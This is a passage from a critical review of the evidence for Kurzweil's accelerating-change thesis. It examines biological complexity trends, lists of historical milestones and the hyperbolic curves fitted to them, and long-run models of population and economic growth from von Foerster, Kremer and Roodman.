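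More recently, Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, extrapolated seven measures, including gene number, cell mass and the energy needed to build a cell, and dated the origin of life to 8.6 billion years ago on average. He calls the analysis speculative and lists its assumptions, including that complexity grew at the same steady rate in early chemistry as in later life. That assumption is the point in dispute, and all seven measures rely on it, so using seven gives little more support than using one.

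### Changing the measure

Genome size doesn't work as a measure for the period that matters most to Kurzweil. Mice and humans have about the same amount of functional DNA, so the line shows none of the differences between them. Sharov and Gordon therefore use other measures for brains and culture.

| What Sharov and Gordon measured | Doubling time they report |
|---|---|
| Functional DNA, from the first cells to mammals | 376 million years |
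| Brain size among hominids | 3.2 million years |
| Number of Chinese characters, over 3,200 years | 825 years |
| Patents | about 25 years |
| Scientific publications, 1900–1960 | 15 years |

The doubling times shrink sharply, but no single quantity sped up. DNA did not begin to double every 3 million years when brains started to grow, and nobody has shown that a doubling of brain size is equivalent to a doubling of the number of scientific papers. Chinese characters are an especially odd choice, since English speakers have used the same 26 letters for centuries while their knowledge grew.

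In a similar comparison, Kurzweil notes that the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while computers doubled in capacity every year. Computers clearly improved faster, but the comparison doesn't establish whether either process was accelerating.

### Gould's wall and McShea's tests

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution has any general tendency toward complexity. In an essay for Scientific American, he argued that life began next to a "left wall," the lowest complexity a living thing can have. From there, lineages could become more complex but not much simpler. The complexity of the most complex organisms would therefore increase over time even if complexity brought no advantage on average. Most organisms stayed near the wall, and bacteria remain the most common and successful form of life.

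Suppose a lineage's complexity is equally likely to double or halve every million years, except that it can't fall below the wall. A typical lineage is roughly ten doublings above the wall after 100 million years and roughly twenty after 400 million. Complexity has risen with nothing pushing it upward, but its growth has slowed, because four times as long brought only twice as many doublings.

The most complex lineage gains complexity faster than the typical one. If the number of lineages also grows exponentially, the maximum complexity can rise at a steady percentage rate, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, much like Sharov's. His line is therefore not evidence that selection favors complexity, since he chose the "best performing" groups at each date. He left out plants partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates.

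Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, adds that much of evolution goes toward less complexity. Parasites, for example, can lose genes for anything their hosts provide. Sharov acknowledges that his two smallest genomes come from parasites, so two of his five data points may reflect simplification instead of an early stage of growth.

The biologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to test Gould's argument. As *Evolutionary Trends* explains, he calls a trend driven if most lineages change in the same direction, and passive if they change in different directions. One test is whether the simplest organisms have become more complex. In a driven trend the minimum should rise along with the average, but bacteria still exist, so the overall trend in complexity looks passive. Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. The ancestors must be well above the lower limit on complexity,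 because the descendants of a very simple organism will probably be more complex than it was whether the trend is driven or passive.

Neither result would rule out a drive toward complexity in particular groups. According to *Evolutionary Trends*, a trend can be passive overall but driven within each group, if some groups are driven upward and others downward. Selection may well have favored larger brains among hominids. But a steady drive produces steady growth, so growth would accelerate only if the drive got stronger.

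### The branch that leads to us

Kurzweil's timings also follow one branch of the tree of life, from the first cells to mammals, primates, hominids and *Homo sapiens*. Each group is part of the one before it, so it has to be younger, and a biologist could draw up a similar list for the house mouse. The groups also get smaller. Kurzweil counts body plans, each shared by thousands of species, for the Cambrian but a single species for the recent past, although new species of trilobites also appeared within a few million years during the Cambrian.

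The history of our own branch doesn't support a general law of evolution, because the other branches also had DNA and just as much time, and most of them show nothing like an acceleration toward intelligence. Focusing on our branch is fair if the question is how technology came about, since no other branch produced advanced technology.

A further difficulty is the role of luck in evolution. Gould thought the history of life depended on long chains of unpredictable events, such as the asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs and gave mammals the chance to spread. Kurzweil holds that such disasters increase chaos for a while but eventually deepen the order that evolution creates. That describes what happened to mammals, but it is hard to see how he could know that other disasters would have the same effect.

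### Selection and design

Kurzweil's extension of the law depends on using "evolution" for both natural selection and invention. Both involve trying variations, keeping some and building on the results. But mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, while engineers usually know what problem they want to solve. Engineers can also work for years on a prototype that is worse than the existing product, whereas natural selection tends to eliminate organisms that are worse than their rivals, even if their descendants might have been better.

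Korotayev and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the comparison, list more differences. Offspring do not inherit what their parents learned or acquired, whereas societies can borrow inventions from each other and change themselves on purpose. Biological evolution mostly adds new forms to old ones, while in recent centuries new technologies have tended to replace old ones. For example, bacteria still live alongside animals, but better ways to send messages replaced the telegraph.

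These differences are good reasons to expect technology to change faster than organisms do. They are also reasons to doubt that we can learn much about one from the speed of the other. Kurzweil's first epoch is even less like technology, because atoms don't reproduce or inherit anything.

Kurzweil defines order as information that fits a purpose, and he says that the purpose in biological evolution is survival. Bacteria have survived for at least 3.5 billion years and live almost everywhere, so by this standard they are at least as well ordered as people. He therefore needs a separate argument to treat growth in complexity as growth in order.

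Much of the law survives without the biological part. Engineers still use computers to design better computers, and the charts of price-performance are unaffected. But Kurzweil loses his best reason for thinking that acceleration is a general property of evolving systems, and so for expecting a new paradigm whenever an old one reaches its limits. The biological record doesn't support that expectation very well anyway, since bacteria seem to have reached a limit on genome size billions of years ago and never passed it.

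A more modest argument from biology still works. Culture changes much faster than genes, so a new way of handling information has produced at least one enormous speedup. Vinge used that comparison to argue that machines could bring another speedup, and he didn't need a law covering the whole history of life.

But one can accept past speedups without expecting more. Sharov and Gordon think that the complexity of civilization now doubles about every 20 years and will continue to, held back by shrinking populations, environmental problems and the threat of war, and they saw no sign of a Singularity. They also thought that computing had become a cheap commodity and no longer limited most applications, so further progress in it would be less revolutionary than in the previous three decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown so fast since then that this part of their forecast now looks wrong.

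## Lists of milestones and the curves fitted to them

Kurzweil's best-known evidence for a single acceleration from the first cells to the computer is a set of charts in *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a major event, such as the Cambrian explosion or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. These gaps get shorter toward the present. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that covers billions of years.

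People agree that the milestones fall along a line when plotted, but they disagree about whether the line reflects history itself or the way people choose events for a list that ends in the present.

### Where the events come from

Kurzweil's web page for the first of these charts, *Countdown to Singularity*, cites sources for its events, from a study of carbon in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old to the Computer History Museum's timeline. The page has no table of dates, so the points are hard to check. A second chart, "Canonical Milestones," uses a list by Modis, who published all his dates but rejects the conclusion Kurzweil draws from them. Most later analysis relies on Modis's list. Kurzweil also plotted fifteen lists together to address the suspicion that the trend came from one author's choice of events.

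Modis (2002, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*) began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased. He then collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates in total. They included Sagan's calendar, timelines from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a list from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and one of his own.

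Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that get longer further back in the past. He chose the buckets so that each held one cluster of dates, and he took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

This step largely determines the shape of the result. If each bucket is about twice as long as the next more recent one, and each supplies one milestone, the gaps between milestones will roughly double with each step into the past, whatever the events are. Modis noticed the clusters after plotting the dates at several scales, so they may well be real. But clusters are to be expected when nearly every list includes the Cambrian explosion and the invention of writing, and this agreement doesn't establish that the events in neighboring clusters were equally important.

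The recent milestones depend mostly on Modis's own list. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and Modis thought its calendar format distorted the dates. He added his own list partly to fill this gap.

Modis also wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all milestones are equally important. The added complexity is then a constant divided by that time. By this measure, the milestone of about 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) added 135 times as much complexity as agriculture, because the next milestone came after 45 years instead of 6,093. Since the calculation uses only the intervals between milestones, Modis's complexity curve can't serve as separate evidence of acceleration.

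### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to Modis's list in the form Kurzweil had used, which leaves out the Big Bang. He replaced each wait with its inverse, so that a wait of 50 years becomes a rate of one-fiftieth of a milestone per year. The formula that fitted best was

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

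where t is the calendar year. Its R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, was 0.999, and a perfect fit would be 1.

This is hyperbolic growth, and Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling it exponential. The disagreement is partly about the horizontal axis. On average, each wait is a little less than half as long as the one before, so the rate grows by a roughly constant factor per milestone. The growth is therefore exponential when plotted against the number of milestones, but steeper than exponential when plotted against calendar years, because the milestones come faster. The rate rose 2.5-fold between about 2900 and 440 BCE, and 2.5-fold again between 1775 and 1900. Exponential growth would have taken the same number of years both times, so Korotayev is right about growth over time. He also points out that Kurzweil explained mathematical singularities only a few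 pages after these charts, without noticing that the charts contain one.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a similar list in Moscow at almost the same time as Modis. It has 20 "phase transitions," from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. Neither man knew of the other's work, they had no source in common, and their lists agree closely on only a couple of entries. Yet Korotayev's formula for Panov's list is almost the same as his formula for Modis's, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and 2027 in place of 2029. Korotayev had doubted both lists because of the events chosen and the dates given, and he writes that he took them seriously only after he saw the two fits.

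Korotayev reads 2029 as a turning point after which change slows down, not as the date of a Singularity. He thinks the milestones are following the same pattern as world population, which grew along a hyperbola with nearly the same end date until the early 1970s. Population growth then began to slow, decades before the formula would have reached infinity. Panov, who had used a different method to put the singularity in 2004, later studied the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

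Korotayev is right not to take the formula literally, but hyperbolic growth can end in several ways. For instance, the rate of milestones could level off at a high value instead of falling. We can't tell from his fit which will happen, because the curve matches the data so well up to the last entry that it shows no sign of a slowdown.

### Halving the age

The table gives the most recent entries on Modis's list, with his ages in years before 2000.

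| Milestone | Age | Age ÷ age of the next entry | Wait until the next entry | Wait as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 2.24 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel, writing, first large states | 4,907 | 2.01 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 1.69 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 1,440 | 2.67 | 901 | 63% |
| Renaissance, printing, New World | 539 | 2.40 | 314 | 58% |
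| Steam engine, American and French revolutions | 225 | 2.25 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, electricity, airplane | 100 | 2.00 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy, World War II | 50 | 10.00 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – | – |

Each milestone is roughly half as old as the one before, down to the entry for 50 years ago. From the Milky Way onward, the interval between one milestone and the next is between a third and three-quarters of the earlier milestone's age, except for the last interval, which is 45 years.

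If every entry on a list is half as old as the one before, an event A years ago is followed by one A/2 years ago, so the wait is A/2 years and the rate is 2/A per year. Korotayev's formula is the same, except that it has 2.054 instead of 2 and measures time from 2029 instead of the present. His constant therefore depends mainly on how closely the list maker spaced the entries. On a list with twice as many entries, evenly spaced on the same logarithmic scale, the constant would be about 3.4.

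So anyone who lists the same number of milestones for each halving of age will produce the straight line. One entry might cover the period from 8,000 to 4,000 years ago, the next from 4,000 to 2,000 years ago, and so on. The line will appear whatever happened in those periods, as long as the author finds something worth listing in each.

The R² of 0.999 is much less impressive than it looks, because the waits range from 6 billion years to 45 years, and over such a span even a 30 percent error hardly shows on a logarithmic scale. Counting back from 2000 instead of fitting an end date still gives an R² of about 0.999. The same number of events scattered at random over the same logarithmic scale typically gives about 0.97.

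The end date also depends on very few milestones. Moving it from 2000 to 2029 changes the time between agriculture and the end date by 0.3 percent, so only the last few milestones can distinguish between the two dates, and they imply different end dates. With Korotayev's constant, the gap between the Renaissance and the next milestone gives 2106, the gap after the steam engine gives 2032, the gap after 1900 gives 2003, and the gap after 1950 gives 2042.

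This also makes the match between Modis and Panov less surprising. They used different sources, but both covered billions of years in a few dozen entries at most. Both also wrote shortly after 2000 and ended their lists close to the present. Two such lists will give similar end dates even if they share almost no events.

### Memory and lumping

There are good reasons to think that people choose events this way. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), attributes the line to two habits. List makers want to include recent events so that readers can relate to the list, and they often space events evenly over a scale marked 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. Someone living in 1600 would have found as many world-changing events in the previous century as people now find in the twentieth, but a modern author is likely to reduce them all to "the Reformation."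 The blogger had earlier proposed that breakthroughs came faster over the last two thousand years because there were more people to make them. That would be a real acceleration, but it wouldn't require better tools.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Schmidhuber suggested that human memory may work in the same way. He first made his own list of milestones, counting how many 80-year lifetimes each came before a convergence date of 2040. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The halving continued down to the World Wide Web, at half a lifetime, and he thought the dates were off by not much more than 10 percent.

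Schmidhuber then gave reasons to distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the convergence, which might have led him to notice patterns that suited him. He also imagined a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. Because the second interval is half the first, the historian would expect history to converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber suggested that individuals and whole societies may give the same amount of memory to each of a series of intervals that are exponentially longer the further back they lie. If so, important events will seem to speed up toward the present no matter when a person is born.

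Schmidhuber raised this as a question but didn't test it. Modis had a similar thought in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years, and wrote that the crowding of milestones might be "simply a matter of perception."

Modis has since played down the worry about forgotten milestones. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that people don't forget the most important events, which is surely true of agriculture and the printing press. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for anyone to have forgotten one.

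A list maker can also make an event disappear by combining it with others in one entry. Modis's milestone of 539 years ago combines printing, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method. This is a reasonable choice, but it is also reasonable to list the three separately, at about 1450, 1492 and 1600. The intervals up to the steam engine are then 42, 108 and 175 years. The first of these is shorter than the 45 years between the milestone of 1950 and the Internet, so the list no longer shows a steady acceleration since the Renaissance.

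The dates are also uncertain. In 2002 Modis put the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago. In 2025 he reversed their order, putting *Homo sapiens* at about 267,000 years ago and fire at 700,000. Neither change affects the straight-line fit much, which is another reason not to treat the fit as evidence that the dates are right.

The lumping is even more extreme at the early end of Modis's list, where the first entry is "Big Bang and associated processes." Physicists divide the earliest history of the universe into many stages, some lasting a tiny fraction of a second, but a scale that counts back from the present puts them all at one point. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, accepts that development in the universe slowed for its first billions of years. The acceleration in the charts is therefore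 at most a pattern in the history of the Earth, and Kurzweil's choice to start with the Milky Way helps make it look like a pattern in the history of the whole universe.

### Extending the line

In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly in 2005, Kevin Drum noted that the line on Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart stopped about thirty years before he was writing. He extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been about a week apart. Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's case for intelligent machines, but he wondered why the Singularity was still forty years away if the chart showed it as imminent.

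Kelly took the objection further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that any such chart puts the singularity at the moment when someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin had died in 1790, but the argument doesn't depend on him.)

Kurzweil replied that extending the line is "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. He said the charts were only meant to establish that paradigm shifts had sped up in the past, and that anyone projecting the trend should use ordinary calendar years on the horizontal axis, as he had in another chart showing how long new communication technologies took to spread.

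Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum extended the line only to the present, where a real law ought to hold. Even so, the chart can't be tested there. An event from a month ago appears on the chart only if its successor came within the month, so recent points are low because of how the chart is constructed.

Kelly overstates his case a little, because a chart with these axes doesn't have to slope. A history with one major event every century would give a flat line at 100 years, with no singularity at the end. The chart slopes because the waits between events on these particular lists are proportional to the events' age. Kurzweil's defense then rests on the claim that the events are comparable, and the chart can't support that claim because plotting the events together already assumes it.

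### A model of combinations

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, propose a mechanism that would produce such a list. They assume that new things arise as combinations of existing ones, as when someone joins an engine to a carriage. With M elements, the number of possible combinations grows roughly as 2^M. Larger combinations are less likely to work, so each additional element in a combination reduces its chance of success by a factor α, which lies between 0 and 1. When one adds up all the combinations, the rate of new milestones is

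dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate by the same factor, 1 + α. In continuous time this leads to Korotayev's hyperbola, with α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's.

The model shows that a simple process could generate a hyperbola, but the fit isn't good evidence that this process did, because any list whose entries are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale would fit too. It is also unclear what it would mean for the Cambrian explosion and the fall of Rome to combine. The idea makes more sense for inventions. When Bellina and colleagues applied it to American patents, they counted combinations of technology codes, and the number of patents grew exponentially over time, not hyperbolically.

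Their end dates differ from Korotayev's. With different fitting methods, they get about 2058 (±18 years) for Modis's list and about 2016 (±3 years) for Panov's. The second date has already passed. They conclude that such dates depend heavily on where the data stop and have practically nothing to do with any real limit or slowdown, since the model contains no limits that could cause a slowdown.

Some of the difference arises because Bellina and colleagues mistakenly count the ages of Modis's milestones back from 2020, although he counted from 2000. This moves the Internet from 1995 to 2015 and the milestone that includes World War II from 1950 to 1970. With the correct base year, their method would give 2038 instead of 2058.

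They also argue that the singularity is an artifact of treating time as continuous. Real events come one at a time, and updating the model in fixed steps, such as once a year, keeps the number of milestones finite at every date, though it can still become absurdly large. As an illustration, they calculate the next two milestones step by step, at 2045 and 2065. The second falls after the supposed singularity of 2058. With the correct base year, these milestones would fall in 2025 and 2045.

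The illustration doesn't work as well as they suggest. Its steps get shorter, because each lasts until the next milestone and each wait is about two-thirds as long as the one before. The waits after 2015 are roughly 30, 20, 13 and 9 years, and their total never exceeds about 88 years, however many are added. Repeating the procedure indefinitely therefore puts infinitely many milestones before about 2103, which postpones the singularity by some 45 years but doesn't remove it. Bellina and colleagues call even the 2065 date speculative and would refit the model as new milestones arrive.

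### Modis's forecasts

In 2002 Modis used his list of milestones to make a testable forecast. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes an S-curve's growth rate to the complexity of the milestones. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had peaked around 1990.

That preference depended largely on one milestone. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that the two curves fit about equally well except at the most recent point, the Internet. The exponential implied a wait of about 29 years after the 1950 milestone, but the Internet came after 45. Adding the personal computer as a milestone in about 1975 removes the discrepancy.

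The exponential implied that new milestones would appear in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve implied one in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis found that none of the exponential's five had appeared. He wrote that there had been many smaller advances, but nothing like the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

The exponential forecast actually implied infinitely many milestones by about the end of 2021, not just five. Each wait between milestones is less than half the one before, so the waits after 2009 add up to only about twelve years. That didn't happen on any reasonable definition of a milestone. But Kurzweil had never endorsed the extrapolation, and he had told Drum that a double exponential reaches no mathematical singularity, so the failure counts against Modis's exponential curve more than against Kurzweil's forecast for the 2040s.

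Korotayev's hyperbola is harder to dismiss. Extended step by step from 1995, it implies milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2027. Neural networks that recognize images, mRNA vaccines and capable chatbots could count as the first three, although one could object that none of them yet compares with the steam engine.

Modis was also flexible about what counted as a milestone. He suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a crewed mission to Mars, could count as the milestone of 2033. For 2078 he proposed teleportation or the creation of life. He also mentioned that Boyer's list had included two undated future milestones, in which people first devastate the environment and then disappear, and thought some scientists might find those a better match for his dates.

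By 2025 he had decided that AI became a milestone in 2023, ten years ahead of his forecast. He redid the analysis with 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, drawn from 128 dates, which he again grouped into intervals that are longer further back in time. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the dates, which he checked and edited. The milestone for 2023 covers "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media." On the new S-curve, the next milestone falls between 2050 and 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

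If AI counts as a milestone, it came 28 years after the Internet. The S-curve had implied a wait of 38 years and the exponential about 13, so the S-curve came closer. But 28 years is also the shortest wait on the list, after waits of 50 and 45 years, so believers in acceleration can cite AI as support too. Modis's conclusion that change is now at its peak depends on the shape of the curve he chose, since the waits have not yet begun to lengthen.

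### A fair test

Old lists of milestones could show whether the acceleration is real or an effect of memory. If Korotayev's formula describes history, a careful author in 1800 should have found gaps of about a century between recent milestones, and a curve fitted to that author's list should still have ended around 2029. If memory produces the pattern, the author would instead have listed events from about 25, 50, 100 and 200 years earlier, and the curve would have ended soon after 1800. Nobody seems to have run this test on a proper sample of old lists.

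The few early examples give mixed support to the memory explanation. Henry Adams, writing in 1909, calculated an end date of 1921, as the explanation would predict, but a small change in his assumptions moved it to 2025. François Meyer's four upswings, published in 1947, converge in about 2200 if the intervals keep shrinking at the same rate. That is some 250 years after he wrote, much later than the explanation would predict. But neither man set out to list the most important events of all time, and two examples are too few to test the explanation.

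One could also improve the lists by having judges rate events using a standard that doesn't involve waiting times, such as how many people's work, diet or life expectancy changed within fifty years. The judges would have to search every century equally hard and follow a fixed rule for when several events count as one. That rule would matter most for recent decades, where a judge can treat the transistor, the personal computer and the Internet as one milestone or as three. If the highest-rated events still became more frequent toward the present, that would be evidence of acceleration.

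Modis's latest forecast can be tested fairly cleanly against continued acceleration. If AI in 2023 is a milestone and the intervals between milestones keep shrinking at the old rate, two more of comparable importance should arrive by about 2042. If his new S-curve is right, none should arrive before 2050. Someone other than Modis or Kurzweil would need to decide now what counts as comparable and whether later advances in AI are part of the 2023 milestone or new ones, since that second choice alone could determine which forecast is judged correct.

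## Long-run growth of population and economic output

Population and economic output, unlike milestones, have natural units, and researchers have estimated both for the past million years. These estimates can be used to study whether growth sped up without first deciding how important the printing press was compared with the plow.

Neither population nor economic output measures technology directly. Population can stand in for it if people have about as many children as they can feed, because a better plow or a new crop then leads to more people. Output, the value of everything people produce in a year, is the better choice once people use new technology to get richer instead of raising larger families. The choice makes little difference before 1800, because growth in world output was then mostly growth in population, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

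### Infinity on Friday the thirteenth

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois made the most famous forecast from population data. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption about animals, which compete for food, so that their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. People can communicate and cooperate, so the three supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, left 1958 out of the calculation, and arrived at this formula, in which t is the calendar year:

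N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly the previous two thousand years, with a typical error of about 7 percent. In the fitted curve, population is inversely proportional to the time remaining before a fixed date, raised to the power 0.99. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is practically a hyperbola. It reaches infinity on the date in the title, give or take five and a half years.

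| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.7 billion | about 2.9 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.45 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, population was higher than the formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, points out that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the end date. Population then fell below the prediction, and by 2020 the formula gave a figure more than three times the actual population.

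Von Foerster and colleagues presumably meant the date as a joke, but they were seriously worried about population growth. They thought technology would keep up with the demand for food, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted governments to find a way to keep families to just over two children. Worldwide fertility has since fallen from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s.

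Their formula also works poorly for the distant past. It implies about 28 million people in 5000 BCE, more than five times the usual estimate, and it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago. They acknowledged that the assumption of communication is meaningless that far back.

Hyperbolic growth can come from more than one process. Bellina and colleagues derive it for population by assuming that growth depends on the number of possible pairs of people, which rises with the square of the population. They object to treating population growth as the same pattern as the milestones, where the rate of events follows a hyperbola but the total number of events grows much more slowly.

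### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the hyperbola an economic explanation based on how ideas differ from physical goods. Two farmers can't use one plow at the same time, but any number of them can copy its design, and inventing the design costs the same no matter how many copy it. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents.

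In Kremer's model, output Y depends on technology A and population p, with the amount of land fixed:

Y = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person, A·p^(α − 1), therefore falls as the population grows. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that whenever output per person is above a subsistence level, the population grows until output per person falls back to that level. Population then depends only on technology and grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast. If α is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

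Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate of g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles the rate of technological growth, which allows the population's growth rate to double too. Population therefore follows a hyperbola over time.

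The feedback in Kremer's model differs from Kurzweil's. Existing technology helps Kremer's inventors, since each adds a percentage to it instead of a fixed amount. But with a constant population, that would produce only steady exponential growth, as in the simplest of Kurzweil's equations. The growth rate rises because there are more people, and it should stop rising when the population stops growing.

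Population growth still accelerates if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate of population is then proportional to about the two-thirds power of population. This acceleration is gentler, but population still reaches infinity at a finite date.

One objection is that the most populous countries have often not been the most inventive. Kremer answers that poverty may reduce how much each person invents, and that ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, for example, but could use technology from the whole world. He therefore treats everyone in contact, even indirectly, as the relevant population, and uses the world total for most of his tests.

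Kremer's data run from 125,000 people in 1 million BCE to 5.3 billion in 1990. On average, annual population growth is about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. This relationship accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when he gives longer periods more weight. The second figure is more informative because, without the weighting, the few decades of very fast growth at the end dominate the result.

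### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's more original test uses places that lost contact with each other. As the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, the sea covered the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced further by 1500.

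| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the predicted order, with larger regions more advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with size, the four regions where people survived would have a one in 24 chance of falling in this order.

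The model matches the order of the regions better than their actual figures. Its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual estimate. To match the Old World, Kremer also has to assume that population raises the growth rate more than six times as strongly as it does in his world data. He suggests that part of the gap comes from underestimating the population in 10,000 BCE, or from counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite its limited contact with the rest.

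A larger land area also brings advantages besides more inventors, such as more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates. Four or five regions are too few to separate these effects. But a lack of suitable animals doesn't easily explain why Tasmania lost tools, while the loss makes sense if a skill can disappear when only a few people practice it. The test is therefore decent evidence that the number of people in contact affects technology, but much weaker evidence that world growth followed a hyperbola, since many other curves would put the regions in the same order.

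### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman extended this work from population to output. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each per year, or $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here Y is world output, δ mostly represents the loss of old tools and knowledge, and s sets the strength of the feedback. Average growth is exponential if B is 0 and speeds up as the economy gets larger if B is above 0. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the feedback term about 46 percent larger.

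Earlier researchers usually fitted a smooth curve and treated any departure from it as error. Roodman used mathematics from the pricing of stock options to let each shock affect what follows, so that a plague can delay an invention and everything that depends on it. He simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, output goes to infinity before 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

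Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that a path never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is correct.

Roodman argues that such a model is closer to ordinary economics than it looks. The standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow helped develop in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that the labor force and technology grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. In Roodman's model, people can reinvest output in every input, including technology. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If investment adds one unit to each input, doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy then has four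 times as much to invest, so the next round adds four units to each input. Each input triples, from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

The model fits the past two centuries poorly, however. Roodman tested it by fitting it only to the data before each observation and simulating what would come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of his simulations, while the last four observations, from 1990 on, were all low compared with the simulations. A smooth curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.7 percent a year in 2020, but the world economy grew by an average of only 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

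The model's results also depend on where the data begin. With data from 1 million BCE onward, the fitted model gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because ideas could spread much more easily after people developed language.

He doesn't expect infinite output. The time new ideas take to spread is enough to keep it finite, and natural resources may run out. When he added resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He thinks the slowdown could be a pause of a century or so, and concludes that the human economy is unstable and could spike or plunge. This warning is reasonable, but it fits almost any future except steady growth, so it is a much weaker claim than the forecast of 2047.

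### Guesses about the ancient world

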